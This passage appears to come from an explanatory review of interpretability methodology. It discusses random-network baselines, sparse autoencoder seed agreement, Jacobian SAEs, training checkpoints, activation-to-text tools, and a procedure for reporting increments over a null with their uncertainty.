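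Méloux and colleagues call correcting dead-salmon results "a low bar". One reason is that a trained network may have learned something other than the mechanism. That alternative is more plausible than a random network, and it may also score higher. In the first row of the likelihood-ratio table, 5% of random networks scored highly. If 40% of trained networks without the mechanism also do, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25, and a high score raises the probability that the network has the mechanism only from 25% to 43%.

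A score higher than the random network's also doesn't show that the trained network uses what the method found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize what they see.

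Training itself can produce misleading structure. Some neurons in image networks respond selectively to one class of image, which made them promising candidates for interpretation. According to Biderman and colleagues, later work found that these neurons harmed the network's performance, and a 2023 study explained them as a remnant of early training. A comparison with random networks could correctly show that such neurons come from training, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network relies on them.

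An intervention can show that a component matters, but not necessarily what it does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, but birds recovered their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits further along, so the immediate loss of song did not reliably show what the region itself does. Language models can also partly compensate for the removal of an attention head, by amounts that vary with the input. A lack of effect doesn't show that nothing is there, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that removing one component may have no effect because the network spreads the information over many.

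Beating a random baseline also doesn't show that an explanation is unique. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds share only some of their features. In a test by EleutherAI, two SAEs shared about 53%, and many of the unshared features were interpretable. Both SAEs could score well above a random baseline, but a researcher who trained only one wouldn't know which of its features the other lacked.

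More interventions can sometimes settle which explanation is right. Hu and colleagues describe mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time, while activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might hold the plan alone, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to act. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A comparison with random activity could have shown that the neurons predicted the movement, but not how the two halves were connected.

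### Realism, usefulness and better methods

Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. To them, a random network's score can seem irrelevant. If someone has traced every step of a small network and confirmed that it computes XOR, that explanation is right regardless of what a method returns on other networks, and it would be right even if the network's weights were random. Méloux and colleagues don't reject realism, but they reply that a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm. That evidence is usually missing for large networks, where nobody can trace every step.

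A realist might choose the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do. Méloux and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to narrow the options, but it can leave more than one. In the network with two redundant pathways, the two smallest circuits are equally simple.

Pragmatic engineers judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task. A probe that catches most harmful requests is useful, and its users may not care whether training created the pattern it detects. Biderman and colleagues describe a related view in AI safety, that waiting for deeper understanding is impractical when companies are already deploying models. They agree that short-term measures are often necessary. Méloux and colleagues share much of the pragmatic view but warn that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings without a baseline or an estimate of uncertainty.

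For a pragmatist, though, the natural baseline is often the simplest tool that could do the same job, such as a word counter. A random network is useful mainly for showing how a tool might fail. If a probe works equally well on random layers, it may depend on particular words and could miss a harmful request that avoids them. Biderman and colleagues suggest testing for this directly, using new data in which the supposed mechanism should still work but the shortcuts don't.

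A third group of researchers would attribute the failures to particular methods and expect better methods to fix them. Some evidence supports this view. ACDC passed the reset-network test that two other circuit-finding methods failed, and restricting alignment maps to linear ones removed most of the false matches on partly trained models. Agarriga expects automatic interpretation to improve too, because it is limited by the quality of AI-written descriptions. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, including smaller probes, cross-validation and random baselines themselves, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case.

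The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since anyone who claims to have a better method needs a test that the old one fails. Their larger disagreement is about non-identifiability. A better circuit-finding algorithm can't distinguish between two circuits that fit all the evidence equally well, though a better experiment might. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work from their recommendations. Researchers can look through an SAE's latents for ideas without running random networks, as long as they test those ideas before reporting them as findings.

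## Measures that separate trained from random networks, and how to report the comparison

If random networks also score well on a metric, a high score is no evidence that a trained network has learned a mechanism. A metric can also separate trained from random networks and still be useless. For example, the sum of a network's squared weights often rises during training, so it can distinguish a trained network from its initial checkpoint, but it does not measure anything about what the network computes. A good metric should be high on networks that have the mechanism and low on random networks, for a reason researchers understand. Token entropy only partly meets this standard, because in the later layers it was as high for Heap and colleagues' control with inconsistent embeddings as for the trained network.

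### Sparse connections between latents

An ordinary SAE describes a layer's activations but not how the network computes them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train a pair of SAEs instead, one on the input to an MLP and one on its output. They then measure how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, with entries

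*J*ᵢⱼ = ∂(output latent *i*) / ∂(input latent *j*).

If most entries are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, which makes the computation easier to follow. Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + (λ/*k*²) Σ|*J*ᵢⱼ|,

where *x* and *y* are the MLP's input and output, *k* is the number of latents active at once in each SAE, and λ sets how strongly training favors a sparse Jacobian.

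With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries. Only the active latents matter, so with *k* = 32 the calculation needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token. If each active output latent depended on three active inputs, 96 of those entries, or about 9%, would be large.

Farnik and colleagues counted the Jacobian entries above various thresholds in Pythia-410M and found far fewer in the trained network than in a re-randomized one. Ordinary SAEs also showed a difference, but the Jacobian penalty increased sparsity much more on the trained network than on the random one. Each entry is the slope of an output latent with respect to an input latent, and these slopes also predicted the effects of large changes. When the researchers lowered an input latent by 1 from a typical value of 2.5, the slope predicted the size of the change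 in the output latent almost correctly 97.7% of the time.

Why random networks score low is less clear. A purely linear random layer would preserve superposition, even though it mixes its inputs. The output SAE could use the transformed feature directions as its decoder directions, so each output latent would copy one input latent and only about 32 of the 1,024 entries would be large. The low score therefore presumably depends on the MLP's non-linear step, or on training failing to find this solution.

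The measure also depends on scale because it counts entries above a fixed threshold. If the SAEs stay the same, doubling the MLP's output weights doubles every slope, so more entries exceed the threshold. A fair comparison needs random weights of matching magnitude, or a measure that does not depend on scale, such as the share of the total slope in the largest tenth of entries. Farnik and colleagues describe their result as preliminary.

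### Agreement between seeds

Another candidate measure is whether SAEs that start from different random seeds find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

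By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

SAEs with random directions have low agreement because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never similar. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the chance that two random directions have a similarity of at least 0.7 is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The frozen decoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested should therefore be detectable by their low agreement, since frozen decoders from different seeds would share no directions, and soft-frozen ones almost none.

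A random network is a harder case, because both SAEs see the same activations and could find the same structure in them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checking how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the other 95. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On the trained network, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and unstable latents dominated, although the auto-interpretability scores could still be high.

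This measure separates trained from random networks where auto-interpretability did not, but the reason is again uncertain. These SAEs had 16,384 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, too few for every token to have its own. A trained network gives related words similar vectors, which may lead different SAEs to group them in the same way. Random embeddings have no natural groups, so SAEs trained with different seeds may group them differently. If so, an SAE with more latents than tokens might be stable on a random network too. Training wider SAEs on the same random network would test this.

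Agreement can also be low when the features are real. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, because each SAE divided up the plane differently. Agreement also depends on the SAE's design. In ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five SAEs had only 15 latents each and shared 93% of them on average.

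A fair comparison therefore uses SAEs of the same type and size on both networks, with independent seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. The shared seed could make SAEs from different layers look more alike.

Agreement does detect differences that other metrics miss. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on little data to reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Probing scores were already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, and auto-interpretability scores sometimes exceeded the reference's.

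### Checkpoints and predictions

Partly trained checkpoints are most informative when an ability appears abruptly, because almost any measure can drift over a long training run. Biderman and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, form suddenly early in training. They also cite Kangaslahti and colleagues' finding that the overall loss curve can be smooth even when a model makes separate breakthroughs on particular skills. A researcher who tracked only the overall loss would miss the moments when the score should jump.

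Several abilities may appear together, so timing alone can't show which one a score reflects. Comparing separate training runs can help. For example, six of ten runs might learn a skill while four don't, though all ten are otherwise about equally capable. If the score is high only in those six, that is much better evidence that it reflects the skill than a low score in random networks would be, because the other four runs have learned almost everything except the skill. Biderman and colleagues note that random variation between runs can produce distinct groups like these near the point where an ability emerges.

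An explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find it. The alignment maps for indirect object identification failed this test when the names changed. A random network is a poor baseline for predictions because it gives nearly the same output for every input, which makes it easy to predict. The researcher should instead compare the explanation's predictions with the best predictions someone could make without it.

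If a model gets 90% of addition problems right, always predicting that it will succeed is accurate 90% of the time. An explanation of the model's method that predicts its successes and failures with 94% accuracy reduces the errors per 100 problems from ten to six. Biderman and colleagues regard successful prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, since someone could fit a curve to past results without knowing what drives them.

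### Tools that translate activations into text

Some tools use a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, the target model reads a passage that mentions Lyon, and the language model receives the activations and the question "What country is this city in?" A correct answer may come from the target model's knowledge, or the language model may recover the word "Lyon" from the activations and supply "France" itself.

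Giving such a tool activations from a random network sets a baseline that is too easy to beat, because the tool was not trained on activations like these and will probably fail for that reason alone. Retraining the tool on the random network's activations is fairer. It might then score well, since random layers preserve the words and the second model can infer the answer from them. A baseline that takes less compute gives the second model the original text instead of the activations.

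*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) uses this baseline and finds that, for some tasks, the descriptions don't seem to add anything to what the second model can get from the text. This result mainly reflects a weakness in the tasks. If a tool scores 80% with activations and the text alone gives 78%, the test can show little of what the activations contribute, even if the tool can read things in them that the text doesn't reveal.

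A better test would use information that only the target model has learned. A researcher could train the target model on facts about invented people and check whether the tool can report those facts when the text gives only a name. The natural null is the same model before it learned the facts, tested with the same tool, text and questions. Any correct answers under this null must come from guessing or from the text.

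### A procedure for the comparison

The same reasoning applies to other methods. In the invented film review example, a probe scored 78% on the trained network and 70% on a random one.

1. State the claim precisely. "The network understands sentiment" is too vague to test. "The trained layers make sentiment easier for a linear probe to read than random layers do" is specific enough.
2. Choose a null that removes only what the claim is about. For this claim, keep the trained embeddings and randomize the layers above them.
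3. Match the architecture, the size of the weights, the data and the effort spent on tuning.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on several random networks and, if possible, several trained ones.
5. Report the increment over the null and its uncertainty, along with the p-value from the Monte Carlo test.
6. Correct for all the layers, latents or settings searched, or compare only the best result from each network.

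Random networks need the same search over settings as the trained network. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, but noise makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above their average, so a researcher who tries all 20 on the trained network and only one on each random network will see a gap of about 1.9 points even if there is no real difference. Testing the chosen setting on fresh data removes this false gain, but not the advantage of having found a setting that really does suit the trained network better.

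For the uncertainty, suppose five trained networks average 78% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 20 random networks average 70% with a standard deviation of 1.2. The increment is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(1.5²/5 + 1.2²/20) ≈ 0.72 points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.2 to 9.8 points. The five trained networks account for 86% of the squared standard error, so adding more random ones would hardly narrow the interval. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model several times. With a single trained network, they can still report an increment, but it applies only to that network.

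### Two published checklists

Méloux and colleagues set out a general workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, and Korznikov and colleagues give a four-step checklist for new types of SAE.

| | Méloux and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Define the behavior, inputs, questions, allowed explanations and measure of error | Use the metrics that support the claim of feature learning |
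| Baseline | Any null that suits the claim, such as random weights or shuffled labels | Three SAEs with frozen or partly frozen random parts |
| Uncertainty | Confidence sets, or sensitivity to seeds, data and settings | Several seeds where feasible |
| Competing explanations | Report all those that fit equally well | No step |
| Conclusion | State the remaining error, the assumptions and the scope of the claim | Read the gap on each metric separately, with no overall pass or fail |

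Korznikov and colleagues' checklist is easier to follow because it specifies the baselines down to the distribution of their random directions. But all of its baselines use the trained network, so it can't show whether an SAE would score as well on an untrained one. Méloux and colleagues cover that case but let researchers choose the null, and a researcher could choose an easy one. They acknowledge that researchers can also define the task to favor their preferred explanation, and ask them to report the choice so that readers can judge it. They don't expect every paper to write out the formal definitions.

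Korznikov and colleagues tell researchers to train the baselines with the same data and hyperparameters as the new SAE. The baselines may still be less well tuned. If someone chose the learning rate to suit the new SAE, a baseline with a frozen decoder might do better with a different one, and the gap between the two would look larger than it should.

### What the controls cost

Controls for probes usually take little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that the researcher doesn't have to retrain the network being studied, and that some nulls, such as shuffled labels or a random rotation, take one forward pass or less. Researchers can also estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling activations already stored.

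SAEs take more compute because each baseline needs its own training run. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. Adding the three frozen baselines raises the total from 12 to 48 hours, and using three seeds for each raises it to 144. A Monte Carlo test with 20 random networks would take another 240 hours if each SAE took as long, for only one layer and one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues also limited their runs, using one seed for their main plots and three seeds at only one sparsity level. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting agreement across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, though they note that combining results from several seeds takes more computation.

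Training SAEs on less data could save compute for some metrics. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that 50 million tokens would be enough to compare reconstruction or probing scores, as long as the SAEs for the trained and random networks both use that amount. Comparing seed agreement would need more data, because agreement was still rising at 50 million tokens. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs takes only slightly longer than training two ordinary SAEs. On Pythia-70M, a Jacobian pair took 72 minutes and a single ordinary SAE took 33.

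### Current practice

Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies corrected for multiple comparisons. No one seems to have counted how many interpretability studies use random baselines, but individual papers show which controls researchers have begun to use.

Some papers from 2026 include a random-network baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues call theirs a "dead-salmon baseline". Nalagatla and colleagues use both random-weight models and random sets of tokens.

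Others randomize the choice of component. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a program by trial and error to find circuits in GPT-2, then tested it on seven behaviors it had not seen in training. Removing the circuits it found almost eliminated the behavior, and random subgraphs of the same size did not reproduce it. This control is fairly easy to pass, because it compares circuits chosen by a search with subgraphs chosen at random. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would be stricter.

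Researchers also repeat their own training runs, which shows how much a result varies with the seed. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a model that writes descriptions of latents, reports results for four seeds, with one score averaging 41.05 (standard deviation 0.99), and includes paired significance tests. The five SAEs with 15 latents were the same kind of check. Repeated runs can't show whether a result requires a trained network.

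Repeating the analysis on other trained networks is a separate check, and it also seems uncommon. According to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether it would appear in GPT-2 Small trained from another seed.
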